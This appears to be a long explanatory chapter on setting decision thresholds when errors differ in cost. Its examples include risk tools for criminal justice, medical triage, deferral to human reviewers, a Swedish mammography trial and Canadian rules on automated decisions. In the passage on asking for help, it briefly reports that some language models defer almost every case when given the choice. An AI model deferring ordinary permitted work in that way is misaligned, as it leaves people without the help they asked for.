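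Thresholds are easy to adjust when costs differ between cases. A hospital can use a lower threshold for a suspected heart attack than for a suspected fracture, if the model estimates the probability of each. With weighted training, the developer has to assign a cost to every past case and retrain the model whenever one of those costs changes.

Babii and colleagues also let the costs vary by group. They used records of 8,227 defendants in Broward County, Florida, compiled by the news organisation ProPublica to examine COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Under COMPAS, Black defendants had twice the false positive rate of others. Babii and colleagues found they could equalise the rates in their own models by raising the cost of wrongly flagging a Black defendant. If that cost were 1.5 and every other error cost 1, the threshold for flagging would be 60 percent for Black defendants and 50 percent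 for everyone else.

A flag would then mean a different level of risk for each group, and the model would miss more Black defendants who go on to reoffend. Stating the weights lets others challenge this choice, as Babii and colleagues argue. But the 1.5 comes from a goal about error rates, not from evidence that jail harms one group more, so an agency should describe it as a fairness adjustment and keep it separate from its estimate of harm.

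### The Philadelphia homicide forecasts

Philadelphia's probation department built its cost ratio into the model during training. Most of its officers supervised 150 to 200 people each, and the department wanted to focus on those most likely to kill. Berk and colleagues obtained records of more than 66,000 cases that began between January 2002 and June 2004, although their published results cover 63,190. They trained the model on 30,000 cases and tested it on the rest. In the training cases, 322 people were charged with homicide or attempted homicide within two years.

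They used a random forest, which grows hundreds of decision trees on different random samples and lets the trees vote. To include the officials' 10 to 1 ratio, they drew separate samples of people who had and had not faced a charge, and adjusted the sizes of the two samples. Ratios between 7 to 1 and 12 to 1 didn't change the results enough for the officials to object. On the test cases, the forecasts compared with the outcomes as follows:

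| Outcome within two years | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No homicide charge | 30,652 | 2,193 |
| Homicide or attempted homicide charge | 198 | 147 |

The forest flagged 43 percent of the people who later faced a charge, and about 6 percent of the people it flagged were later charged. At the officials' ratio, its errors on these cases add up to 4,173 units of harm, compared with 3,450 for flagging nobody. The forest therefore did worse than flagging nobody on the test data, as it had on the training data. If the officials had considered a missed killing 20 times as bad as a wrong flag, the forecasts would have been worth using, with 6,153 units of harm compared with 6,900 for flagging nobody.

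Elkan's theorem helps explain the loss. For a ratio of 10 to 1, the trees should have drawn from about 2,968 people without a charge for every 322 with one. Berk and colleagues instead adjusted the samples until wrong flags outnumbered missed cases by about ten to one. Since only 6 percent of the flagged people later faced a charge, at least some of them had a risk no higher than that. Flagging someone with a 6 percent risk makes sense only if a missed killing is about 15 times as bad as a wrong flag, so the sampling gave missed killings more weight than the officials asked for.

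Berk and colleagues also compared the forest with logistic regression, a standard statistical method, which flagged only two people in the training data and was right about one. They attribute the difference to curved relationships that logistic regression missed, such as risk falling steeply between the ages of 18 and 30 and then levelling off. But the logistic regression appears to have used the usual cut-off of one half, and almost nobody's predicted risk is that high when only 1 percent of people face a charge. A cut-off of 1/11 would probably have flagged many more. The comparison therefore does not separate the benefit of a more flexible model from the benefit of including the costs.

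### Durham's HART

Police in Durham, England, used a similar method when deciding what to do with people they had arrested. The Harm Assessment Risk Tool, or HART, was a random forest of 509 trees built from about 104,000 custody records from 2008 to 2012. It labelled people high risk if it forecast a serious offence within two years, moderate risk if only lesser offences, and low risk if none. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that a moderate label made a suspect eligible for Checkpoint, a programme that offered an alternative to prosecution.

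In *Algorithmic Forecasting of Offender Dangerousness for Police Custody Officers*, Urwin (2016) tested HART on all 14,882 custody events from 2013, which were new to the model. The evaluation was not independent, because Urwin was the force's head of criminal justice and Geoffrey Barnes, who built the model with the force, supervised the research. The table gives each combination as a percentage of all events.

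| Forecast | Serious offence | Lesser offence only | No offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 6.26 | 10.01 | 2.23 |
| Moderate risk | 4.88 | 32.53 | 13.55 |
| Low risk | 0.73 | 5.81 | 24.02 |

HART's forecasts were correct in 62.8 percent of cases, down from an estimated 68.5 percent on the data used to build it. The error the force most wanted to avoid was labelling as low risk someone who then committed a serious offence. In a University of Cambridge article, Barnes described the system as "98% accurate at avoiding this most dangerous form of error".

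That figure means 2.4 percent of the people HART labelled low risk later committed a serious offence. Since about 12 percent of all custody events led to one, labelling everyone low risk would have scored 88 percent on the same measure. HART did considerably better, but of the people who later committed serious offences, it labelled only 53 percent high risk. It labelled another 41 percent moderate risk, which would have made them eligible for Checkpoint. These mistaken moderate labels more than doubled as a share of all cases between the construction and validation data.

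Urwin credits the built-in costs with keeping the worst error rare. Urwin also argues that the model became more cautious as offending changed, but its trees stayed the same. The worst error may have been rare partly because the low-risk group was easy to identify, with an average of 0.6 previous offences compared with 32 in the high-risk group.

Urwin also reports "cost ratios" for HART, but these are ratios of error counts. In the validation, 332 people labelled high risk committed no offence and 108 labelled low risk committed a serious one, a ratio of about 3 to 1. These counts don't show what cost ratio the force chose.

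Urwin looked more closely at three of the 108 worst errors. In one, 198 trees had voted for low risk, 196 for moderate and 115 for high, so HART labelled the suspect low risk by a margin of two votes. A calibrated probability of serious offending would have alerted the custody officer to this uncertainty. It is also unclear how many of the 108 were real errors, because police took no further action over the later arrests in two of the three cases and a court acquitted the suspect in the third.

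The force also asked custody officers to make their own forecasts without seeing HART's. In an early sample of 888 cases, the officers agreed with HART 56 percent of the time and chose the high-risk label less than half as often as HART did. In preliminary results from a longer comparison, HART was right in 53.8 percent of cases and the officers in 52.2 percent (Thompson, 2022, *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending*).

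Overall accuracy is a poor way to judge a tool that its developers deliberately designed to make one kind of error more often than another. HART's low-risk labels were right 78.8 percent of the time, compared with 66.5 percent for the officers' labels. This difference was much larger than the one in overall accuracy, and it was in the predictions that mattered most to the force. To choose between HART and the officers, the force would need the full table of errors for both, weighted by how serious it considers each kind.

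Durham stopped using HART in September 2020. It told Thompson's publication, *Police Professional*, that refining and refreshing the model to meet ethical and legal requirements took too many resources.

### Using the same ratio for a different action

Philadelphia's officials thought a wrong flag would do little harm because they planned to send flagged people to a special unit, where each officer had fewer than 20 cases and could offer therapy, health programmes and job training. Berk and colleagues report that the city's judges then asked for the same forecasts to help them set bail, which determined who awaited trial in jail (about 6,000 people) and who stayed free (another 30,000).

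If the judges had jailed all 2,340 people flagged in the test data for the full two years, the total jail time would have been about 380 months for each person charged with homicide or attempted homicide. In Stevenson and Mayson's survey, the median respondent considered a month in jail as bad as an aggravated assault. By that measure, the harm prevented would equal the harm of jailing only if each of those crimes were as bad as 380 aggravated assaults. The officials set their ratio with supervision in mind, and it does not support that valuation.

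In Durham, a false positive could also do more harm than the force's own description suggested. Urwin describes the consequences of wrongly labelling someone high risk as intensive police attention and wasted resources. But *FOI reveals over 12,000 people profiled by flawed Durham police predictive AI*, published by Fair Trials, a group that campaigns against such tools, reports that a high-risk label ruled out diversion from prosecution. The group obtained figures showing that HART had assessed 12,200 people, with about 3,300 high-risk results. If the validation figures held, about two thirds of those labels went to people who would not commit a serious offence within two years. Some of them may have received a criminal record that diversion would have spared them.

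Oswald, Urwin, Barnes and their colleagues now advise police forces to justify any precautionary weighting against false negatives and to consider the consequences of wrong forecasts. A force has to justify the weighting for a specific action, so an agency that wants to use an existing forecast for something else should set a new cost ratio first. The developer then has to change only the threshold if the model reports a calibrated probability, but has to train a new random forest if the ratio is built into the trees, as in Philadelphia and Durham.

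## Capping the rate of the graver error

Some people would rather not say how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed emergency. They can instead cap the rate of the graver error and ask the developer to minimize the lesser error within that limit. For example, a hospital might require its advisor to miss no more than 5 percent of true emergencies.

In the running example, 117 of the 1,000 patients have an emergency, so a 5 percent cap allows about six misses. Sending home all 600 patients in the lowest-risk group would miss 12. The hospital can therefore send home only about 292 of them, and it makes about 596 needless referrals. With a cost ratio of 10 to 1 and no cap, it would make 295.

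### Turning a cap into a threshold

Statisticians call this approach Neyman-Pearson classification, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who designed hypothesis tests in the same way. If the hospital lowers the threshold only until the advisor misses at most 5 percent of the emergencies in its records, there is roughly an even chance that the advisor will miss more than 5 percent of new ones, because the error rate in a sample is about as likely to be below the true rate as above it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, set thresholds this way on 1,000 simulated datasets, and only about half of them kept the true error rate below 5 percent.

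Their solution is to keep some emergencies out of the training data, score them with the finished model and rank the scores from lowest to highest. If the developer sets the threshold at the lowest score, the advisor catches all of these emergencies. If the developer sets it at the fifth lowest, the advisor misses four. For n emergencies, m misses and a cap of α, the chance that the true miss rate is above the cap is at most

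Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(n, i) · αⁱ · (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. The sum is the probability of seeing m or fewer misses if the true rate were exactly α. The developer chooses the largest m that keeps this probability below a chosen tolerance, such as 5 percent. With that tolerance, 200 emergencies and a 5 percent cap, the advisor may miss at most four emergencies, even though 5 percent of 200 is ten. The scores don't have to be calibrated, because the method uses only their order.

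A hospital can also set several caps. *HNPclassifier* (2026), a software package, applies the method to ordered classes, so a triage system could have one cap on how often it underrates patients who need resuscitation and another for patients who can wait an hour.

### How many emergencies the hospital needs

If the advisor misses none of the n emergencies, the sum reduces to (1 − α)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence, this must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least log(0.05)/log(1 − α).

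| Cap on missed emergencies | Emergencies needed with no miss | Emergencies needed with one miss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 59 | 93 |
| 1 percent | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 4,742 |

In the running example, about one patient in nine has an emergency, so the hospital would need records of some 500 patients to establish the 5 percent cap and more than 25,000 to establish the 0.1 percent cap. A developer would need about 300 to 3,000 confirmed cases of acute coronary syndrome, with none missed, to promise the miss rate of 0.1 to 1 percent that most of the Dutch family doctors would accept. The main triage analysis by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues included 64 emergencies, enough to support a 5 percent cap only if a model caught every one.

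The rarer a disaster is, the harder it is to guarantee a cap on the rate of missed cases. Tong and colleagues applied their method to forecasts of state-led mass killings, using 6,365 observations of which only 60 preceded a killing. They suggested that forecasters who could tolerate false alarms in up to 40 percent of the other cases might accept 90 percent confidence of missing no more than 20 percent of the killings. Their method sets aside half of the 60 cases for choosing the threshold, and 30 cases can't establish a miss rate below about 7 percent with that confidence, even if the model catches them all. An asylum agency would find it even harder to set such a cap, because it seldom learns which of the people it removed were persecuted.

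### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a method that needs fewer cases but gives a weaker guarantee. The developer defines a loss for each case, with a maximum of B, and a setting that makes the advisor more or less cautious. The developer then selects the least cautious setting for which

(total loss on n past cases + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

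This adds one imaginary case with the worst possible result. If the past cases are all emergencies and each miss counts as a loss of 1, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 200 emergencies and a 5 percent cap, the advisor may now miss up to nine instead of four. Nineteen emergencies with no miss are enough to meet the cap.

The guarantee covers only the expected loss. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this expectation averages over the past cases the developer might have drawn as well as over the new case. But a hospital has only one set of past cases. If it sets the threshold at the lowest score among 19 emergencies, its true miss rate has about a 38 percent chance of exceeding 5 percent and about a 14 percent chance of exceeding 10 percent. For an irreversible harm, the Neyman-Pearson method is safer because it limits the chance of choosing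 a threshold with too high a miss rate.

Conformal risk control is more useful when errors come in degrees. Angelopoulos and colleagues used it to mark polyps in images of the gut, with a 10 percent cap on the average share of a polyp that the software missed. They set the threshold on 1,000 images and tested it on 781 others, repeating this with 1,000 random splits. The average share missed was 9.87 percent. The software could produce such an average by missing the edge of every polyp or by missing one polyp in ten completely, which are very different results for a patient.

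The method also requires that more caution never increases the loss. This requirement would fail if a hospital counted deaths from overcrowding, because referring more patients could then increase the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that when the requirement fails, the loss can exceed the cap by almost any amount. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves an approximate guarantee for losses that violate the requirement, provided the developer has enough past cases for the number of settings under consideration.

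### If new cases differ from old ones

Both methods assume that new cases resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Conformal risk control requires the cases to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. A new virus would break this assumption in triage, and a coup in a country that many asylum seekers come from would break it in asylum decisions.

Angelopoulos and colleagues calculated that each past case raises the upper bound on the expected loss by B times the distance between that case's distribution and the new case's. This distance is the largest difference between the two distributions' probabilities for any event. With 200 past cases and a distance of half a percentage point each, a 5 percent bound becomes 105 percent, which guarantees nothing. The advisor may still perform well, but the hospital would need new data to establish that. If the hospital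 knows how its mix of patients has changed, and the same symptoms still imply the same risk, it can reweight the old cases and keep the guarantee.

### An average over cases

A cap on the wrong average protects nobody. In the running example, a hospital could meet a 12 percent cap on errors of all kinds by sending home all 1,000 patients, since only 117 of them have an emergency. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, found this problem in a benchmark of 15 datasets. They used conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one at a stated rate. Some models met their overall target while including the true answer for less than 1 percent of the rare class. Calibrating each class separately raised the rare class's rate by an average of 61.7 percentage points. (Singh and colleagues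 also pass ambiguous cases to a human, which a cap alone doesn't do.)

A cap on missed emergencies limits only the average miss rate across all emergencies. Suppose a hospital sees 900 emergencies among younger patients and misses 2 percent of them, and sees 100 among very old patients and misses 32 percent. It misses 50 of 1,000 overall, which meets a 5 percent cap. The hospital could set a separate cap for each group, but it would need at least 59 emergencies from each. *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) combines a cap with a requirement of equal treatment between groups. No such method equalizes the risk for everyone within a group, so an advisor could meet every cap while missing nearly all patients with one unusual set of symptoms.

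### Trauma care

Trauma care already works roughly this way. Ambulance crews decide whether an injured person needs a specialist trauma centre. Under-triage means a severely injured patient doesn't get trauma care, and over-triage means someone with lesser injuries does. According to *Triage Errors in Primary and Pre–Primary Care*, the American College of Surgeons has suggested accepting an under-triage rate of 5 percent and an over-triage rate of 25 to 35 percent. In earlier guidance, the College accepted over-triage of up to 50 percent. Its *Resources for Optimal Care of the Injured Patient* (2022) requires trauma centres to audit both rates when they review how they call out their trauma teams.

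Many systems miss these targets. *Accuracy and influencing factors of the Field Triage Decision Scheme* cites a review of 21 studies in which under-triage ranged from 1 to 71.9 percent and over-triage from 19 to 79 percent. *New Study Finds 34% of Severely Injured Patients Undertriaged* (2014), from Nationwide Children's Hospital, reports that 34 percent of major trauma patients in the United States were under-triaged in 2010. Trauma News reported that patients aged 85 and over were about twice as likely to be under-triaged as younger adults. Meeting a cap on under-triage also requires enough beds. Treating everyone the system missed would have required 51.5 percent more capacity at the leading trauma centres, which *Undertriage of major trauma patients in the US emergency departments* (2014) considered infeasible.

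A Swiss trauma centre had 20 percent under-triage and 76 percent over-triage. *Simple modification of trauma mechanism alarm criteria published for the TraumaNetwork DGU®* calculates that if staff had applied the centre's alarm criteria correctly, under-triage would have been 4.6 percent, just within the 5 percent cap, but over-triage would have been about 87 percent. One criterion called for an alarm for car and truck passengers because of the type of accident. Dropping it would have avoided 257 needless alarms but missed 8 more severe injuries, raising under-triage to about 7 percent. To stay within the cap, a centre therefore has to keep the criterion and accept about 32 needless alarms for each severe injury it catches.

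### When no threshold meets the cap

*Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) studies automated decisions made with no human available, such as whether to let a prompt through to a language model. It uses models that return a score instead of text. Its "risk budget" caps the share of harmful items among those the system lets through. If the system is unsure, it takes the cautious action and blocks the item.

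The study compared three ways to choose the threshold, using 47 combinations of model and dataset at six budgets from 5 to 50 percent, for a total of 282 settings. The naive rule treats the scores as accurate, so for a 5 percent budget it lets through everything scoring below 5 percent. The empirical rule picks the loosest threshold that meets the budget on past cases. The third rule, Learn Then Test, checks thresholds in an order fixed in advance and stops at the first one that fails a statistical test. The test uses the same sum as the Neyman-Pearson method, here with 90 percent confidence.

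| Rule | Settings with a measurable result | Settings over budget |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 250 | 105 (42.0 percent) |
| Empirical | 209 | 108 (51.7 percent) |
| Learn Then Test | 153 | 12 (7.8 percent) |

Learn Then Test found no acceptable threshold in 129 of the 282 settings, including 37 of the 47 at the 5 percent budget. In those settings the system has to block everything, as a hospital would have to refer every patient. The percentages therefore somewhat overstate the rule's performance, because it sets no threshold in the hardest settings. Still, it failed only 12 times, compared with 105 and 108 for the other rules. Its failures were also smaller, at most 3.5 percentage points over budget compared with 73 for the naive rule.

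The statistical test can make a system less cautious. On one dataset with a 15 percent budget, the naive rule let through 68.7 percent of harmless prompts, while Learn Then Test let through 96.8 percent and stayed within the budget. A better model also helps. Fine-tuning one small model increased the number of settings with an acceptable threshold from 13 to 31 out of 36. Messoudi and Mansar used English-language benchmarks and did not test adaptive attackers or changes in the cases.

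In the running example, their budget also caps the share of emergencies among patients sent home, not the share of emergencies missed. A hospital could send home 780 patients, 39 of them with an emergency, and meet a 5 percent cap while missing a third of all emergencies. Durham's "98% accurate" claim for HART used the same kind of measure. An agency that wants to limit missed emergencies should therefore divide the misses by the number of emergencies, not by the number of people it sent home.

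### The cost ratio that a cap implies

An agency that sets a cap doesn't have to state how much worse one error is than the other, but once the data are fixed, the cap implies a ratio. Under the 5 percent cap, the lowest-risk patients the hospital refers have a 2 percent risk, so referring them means 49 needless referrals for each additional emergency caught. The hospital therefore acts as if a missed emergency were 49 times as bad as a needless referral, though someone who chose the cap on principle may not believe this. The implied ratio can change abruptly. A 10 percent cap still implies 49 to 1, but a 12 percent cap implies about 6 to 1, because the hospital can then send home some patients with a 15 percent risk.

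The ratio also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose emergencies and harmless complaints each look the same as before, but one kind becomes ten times as common:

| Mix of patients | Emergencies | Other patients | Emergencies missed under the cap | Needless referrals per additional emergency caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 117 | 883 | 6 | 49 |
| Ten times as many harmless complaints | 117 | 8,830 | 6 | 490 |
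| Ten times as many emergencies | 1,170 | 883 | 58 | 4.9 |

In the second row, meeting the cap requires a very large number of needless referrals, which may delay care for patients who need it. In the third row, the cap is too lax. A hospital with a cost ratio of 10 to 1 should refer everyone, but the cap allows it to miss 58 emergencies that it could catch by making about five needless referrals for each.

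This stability can also be an advantage. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example in which cases where the graver error is possible become half as common as the others. The capped threshold doesn't move, and the graver error still occurs in 5 percent of those cases. A threshold that minimises total errors does move, and the rate becomes 25.7 percent. A cap is useful if the training data have an artificial mix of cases, or if an agency has promised the public a maximum miss rate that outsiders can check.

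For triage, the best approach is probably to set the threshold from a cost ratio and use a cap to check the result. The hospital should calculate the ratio that the cap implies and recalculate it whenever its patient mix changes. If doctors consider ratios between 5 and 20 reasonable and the cap implies 490, they should revise the cap or look for a better test.

Removal decisions also need a limit on the risk to each person. An agency could keep its overall rate of wrongful removals below 5 percent and still remove someone who faces a 50 percent risk of torture, as long as it made few mistakes in other cases. Article 3 forbids that removal whatever the agency's overall rate.

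## Choosing which cases go to a human

Deferral means that an advisor passes a case to a person instead of making a recommendation. The developer has to decide which cases to defer, based on how much worse one type of error is than the other, the cost of a review, and how often the reviewer is wrong.

### When a review is worth its cost

Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, showed that a pattern-recognition system should reject an input whenever guessing what it is has a higher expected loss than rejecting it. Chow treated all errors as equally bad, but the same reasoning works when some errors are worse than others.

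Suppose a missed emergency counts as a loss of 10, a needless referral as a loss of 1, and a review by a senior doctor who is never wrong as a loss of 0.3. For a patient with risk p of an emergency, sending them home has an expected loss of 10p and referring them has an expected loss of 1 − p. Review has a lower expected loss than sending them home if p is above 0.03, and a lower expected loss than referring them if p is below 0.70. The doctor should therefore review every case with p between 0.03 and 0.70.

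Real reviewers make mistakes. Singh and colleagues account for this by adding the reviewer's error rate, e, multiplied by the cost of the error:

cost of deferring = 0.3 + e·[10p + (1 − p)]

If the doctor is wrong one time in ten, this becomes 0.4 + 0.9p, and the band narrows to about 0.04 to 0.32. Pauker and Kassirer's formulas for ordering a medical test give the same two limits when the doctor takes the place of the test.

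The upper limit falls by more than half, while the lower one rises only slightly. Out of 100 patients with a 60 percent risk, the doctor would wrongly send home 6 who have an emergency, at a cost of 60. Referring all 100 without a review would cost only 40. The effect on the 1,000 patients in the running example is as follows:

| Who sees the doctor | 2 percent risk (600) | 15 percent risk (300) | 60 percent risk (100) | Total harm |
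|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 120 | 255 | 40 | 415 |
| Both riskier groups, doctor never wrong | 120 | 90 | 30 | 240 |
| Both riskier groups, doctor wrong one time in ten | 120 | 160.5 | 94 | 374.5 |
| Middle group only, doctor wrong one time in ten | 120 | 160.5 | 40 | 320.5 |

Sending a case to a fallible person is therefore not always the cautious choice. It helps when the right decision is unclear, but does harm when the advisor would have chosen the safer option with good reason. At these costs, no case should go to a doctor who is wrong more than about one time in three.

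The same limits apply to the risk of persecution if a wrongful removal is assigned a harm of 10 and wrongly letting someone stay a harm of 1. An official should review claimants whose risk is between 4 and 32 percent. Reviewing those above 32 percent would mostly create chances to remove a refugee by mistake. If the law requires an official to sign every decision, the agency could let one official grant protection in these cases but require two to refuse it.

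### Reviewers with the opposite tilt

A single error rate doesn't show which kind of mistake a reviewer tends to make. Suppose one doctor misses 30 percent of emergencies and needlessly refers 2 percent of healthy patients, while another misses 2 percent and needlessly refers 30 percent. The first should see only patients with a risk between about 5 and 17 percent, and the second those between about 6 and 44 percent. If the hospital sent 100 patients with a 60 percent risk to the first doctor, 18 of the 60 emergencies would be sent home, and the total harm would rise from 40 to 211. Even if the developer had built the right cost ratio into the advisor, this doctor would reverse its effect for these high-risk patients.

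If a reviewer's bias is predictable, a system can learn to correct it. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather model that tracks daily changes well but always forecasts too high. The paper's method learns how to adjust each expert's answers while it learns whose answers are worth paying for. On four test datasets, it had a lower total cost than seven methods that used the answers unchanged.

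The method corrects numerical forecasts and requires the true outcome after every case. A hospital could use it to adjust doctors' risk estimates, but an asylum agency seldom learns the outcomes. In either setting, it is simpler to ask reviewers for a probability instead of a decision and then apply the institution's own threshold. This removes differences in how reviewers weigh the two errors, but not bias in how they judge the risk.

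### Learning to defer

Reviewers may be much better at some cases than others. A doctor can examine a patient, while the model has only the information on a form. The same doctor might be wrong 5 percent of the time about chest pain and 30 percent of the time about confusion in older patients. If two such patients each have a 15 percent risk, the hospital should have the doctor review the patient with chest pain and should refer the confused patient directly.

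*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2018) proposed training a model to account for the person who will handle the cases it passes on. That person may know things the model doesn't, or may be biased. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a training method that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, finds the best division of cases between the model and the person. The developer trains a predictor together with a router, which assigns each case to the predictor or the person. Later versions train only the router and leave an existing predictor unchanged.

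*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that learns from past cases to predict which expert has the lowest expected loss for a new case. The loss from choosing an expert is the harm from that expert's error plus the expert's fee.

Training a router to choose which cases go to a person requires the facts of each past case, the correct answer and the person's decision. Without the person's decisions, the developer can't tell where the person does better than the model. A hospital could collect these records if it followed up the patients it sent home. An asylum agency has many recorded decisions but knows few of the outcomes. It could use appeal rulings instead, but the router would then learn when officials tend to agree with appeal judges, not when they correctly recognise danger.

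Collecting these records from several experts is expensive because standard training asks every expert about every case. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that asks at most one expert per case and concentrates on cases where the routers still under consideration disagree. It matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40 percent of the queries. This budget covers only training queries, so a hospital would still need a separate limit on how many patients its doctors review each day.

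Routers can also underuse specialists. If a general physician is the best choice for nearly every patient, a router may learn to send everyone there, including the few poisoning cases that need a toxicologist. *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (Cortes, Mao and colleagues, 2026) counters this by adjusting the training separately for each expert, and reports clear improvements in image classification and in choosing between language models. The method helps with rarely used experts, which is a different problem from rare emergencies, because the best doctor for a rare condition may also be the best for every other complaint.

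Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues also let the router choose what extra information an expert receives. The information is worth acquiring if it reduces that expert's expected loss from errors by more than the penalty for acquiring it. In a removal case, a medical report on a claimant's scars might help an official with no medical training more than it would help an official who has seen hundreds of such reports. All three studies used benchmark datasets, so they provide little evidence about tired doctors or officials under political pressure.

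### A benchmark of deferral with unequal costs

Singh and colleagues, again with costs of 10 and 1, tested a method that chooses cases using conformal prediction sets calibrated separately for each class. If a case's set contains one answer, the system acts on it. If the set contains both answers, or neither because the case is unlike any in the data, a human decides. The basic rule doesn't include the cost of a review, so it can defer many more cases than Chow's rule would.

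With a review cost of 0.5, the paper reports an average cost of 0.313 per case, compared with 0.510 for a threshold without deferral, which would be a saving of 39 percent. But its summary table gives the threshold's cost as 0.340, which would reduce the saving to about 8 percent. The table also shows that the paper's method sends 72 percent of cases to a human. At 0.5 each, those reviews alone would cost 0.36 per case, more than the reported total.

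Deferral is worthwhile only if each review costs less than the reduction in error costs per case divided by the share of cases deferred. In the table, errors cost 0.340 per case with the threshold and 0.021 with deferral, and 72 percent of cases are deferred, so a review must cost less than 0.319/0.72, or about 0.44. This assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. Singh and colleagues estimate that the savings disappear once reviewers are wrong 18 percent of the time. The benchmark supports the idea that deferral can reduce harm, but a hospital shouldn't rely on the size of the reported saving.

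### Asking for help before an irreparable mistake

Most learning algorithms improve by trial and error, which is unacceptable if one mistake can be fatal. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study a system that can ask a mentor what to do before it acts. They score it by the probability that it never causes a catastrophe, which is the product of its chances of avoiding one at each step. A system that is 99.9 percent safe at every step has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

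Their first result is that, in the worst case, a system that asks for help in a shrinking share of cases is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always have prevented one. This happens because new situations can keep arising in which earlier answers don't help.

They then prove that a system can do much better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn. As the number of decisions grows, the share of cases where it asks for help falls towards zero, and so does the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor. The proof also assumes that an action the mentor considers safe in one case is probably safe in a similar one. This assumption may be reasonable for common symptoms, but it is harder to accept in asylum cases, where two claimants with nearly identical files may come from villages on opposite sides of a front line. The system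 also learns to copy the mentor's mistakes, so the guarantee is only as good as the mentor.

*Strategic Decision Support for AI Agents* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that caps how often an AI agent works alone when help would have improved its answer. The agent asks for help when its estimated chance of benefiting is above a threshold, which the method adjusts as results come in. Nobody finds out whether help would have been useful when the agent doesn't ask, so the method also requests help in a small random share of the remaining cases.

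A hospital could do the same. If it reviewed a random 5 percent of the patients its advisor would have sent home and found two emergencies, it could estimate about 40 in the whole group. These checks only add a review, so they don't expose anyone to extra danger unless the review causes delay or mistakes. But the cap counts every missed chance to improve an answer equally. A hospital that cares most about missed emergencies should count only the cases where help would have prevented one.

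Some language models defer almost every case if given the choice. In tests on medical diagnosis, household planning, mathematics and questions about data tables, Kiyani and colleagues' method deferred much less often than a language model that chose when to defer, and had a similar or lower rate of missed opportunities.

### The Swedish breast-screening trial

The best evidence on using AI to allocate human attention comes from MASAI, a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial assigned 105,934 women either to this standard double reading or to a system in which AI helped decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

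*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI that scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations scoring 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2 percent scoring 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas for them to check. When the software failed to analyse an examination, the woman received the standard double reading, so a technical failure led to more human attention.

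| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

AI-supported screening found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost no increase in false positives. Some of the extra cancers were at an early stage and might never have caused harm, so the higher detection rate alone doesn't prove that the women were better off. Missing a cancer is the more serious error, and a better measure of it is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one.

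Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents this as a 12 percent reduction, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and did. The trial therefore shows that the system saved a great deal of work without greatly increasing missed cancers, and may have reduced them.

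Radiologists gave the most attention to the examinations with the highest scores. This is compatible with the advice not to send high-risk emergency patients for review, because even a top score left it uncertain whether a woman should be recalled. If all 420 cancers in the AI group had been among the 3,800 examinations that scored 10, only 11 percent of those women would have had cancer, so most of them were healthy.

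The trial doesn't show how much of the benefit came from assigning one reader or two, because the radiologists also saw the AI's scores and marks. It used one AI system and fairly experienced readers in one country. A human read every examination, so the results don't support letting software clear patients on its own.

### Rules that require a human

Governments usually decide when a human must be involved based on the type of decision, not the individual case. Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to assess a system's impact and publish the results before they start using it. The assessment places the system at one of four levels. Software may decide without direct human involvement at the lower two levels, but a human must make the final decision at the upper two. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains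 that the rules also cover systems that only assist an officer.

Canada links these levels to reversibility. An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* described decisions with little impact as reversible and brief, and those with a very high impact as "irreversible and perpetual". In the current version, the level depends on a total score that also reflects the context and the risks in the data, so an irreversible decision could get a lower level if it scores well on everything else. It would be safer to require a human decision whenever the harm to a person would be irreversible, whatever the total score.

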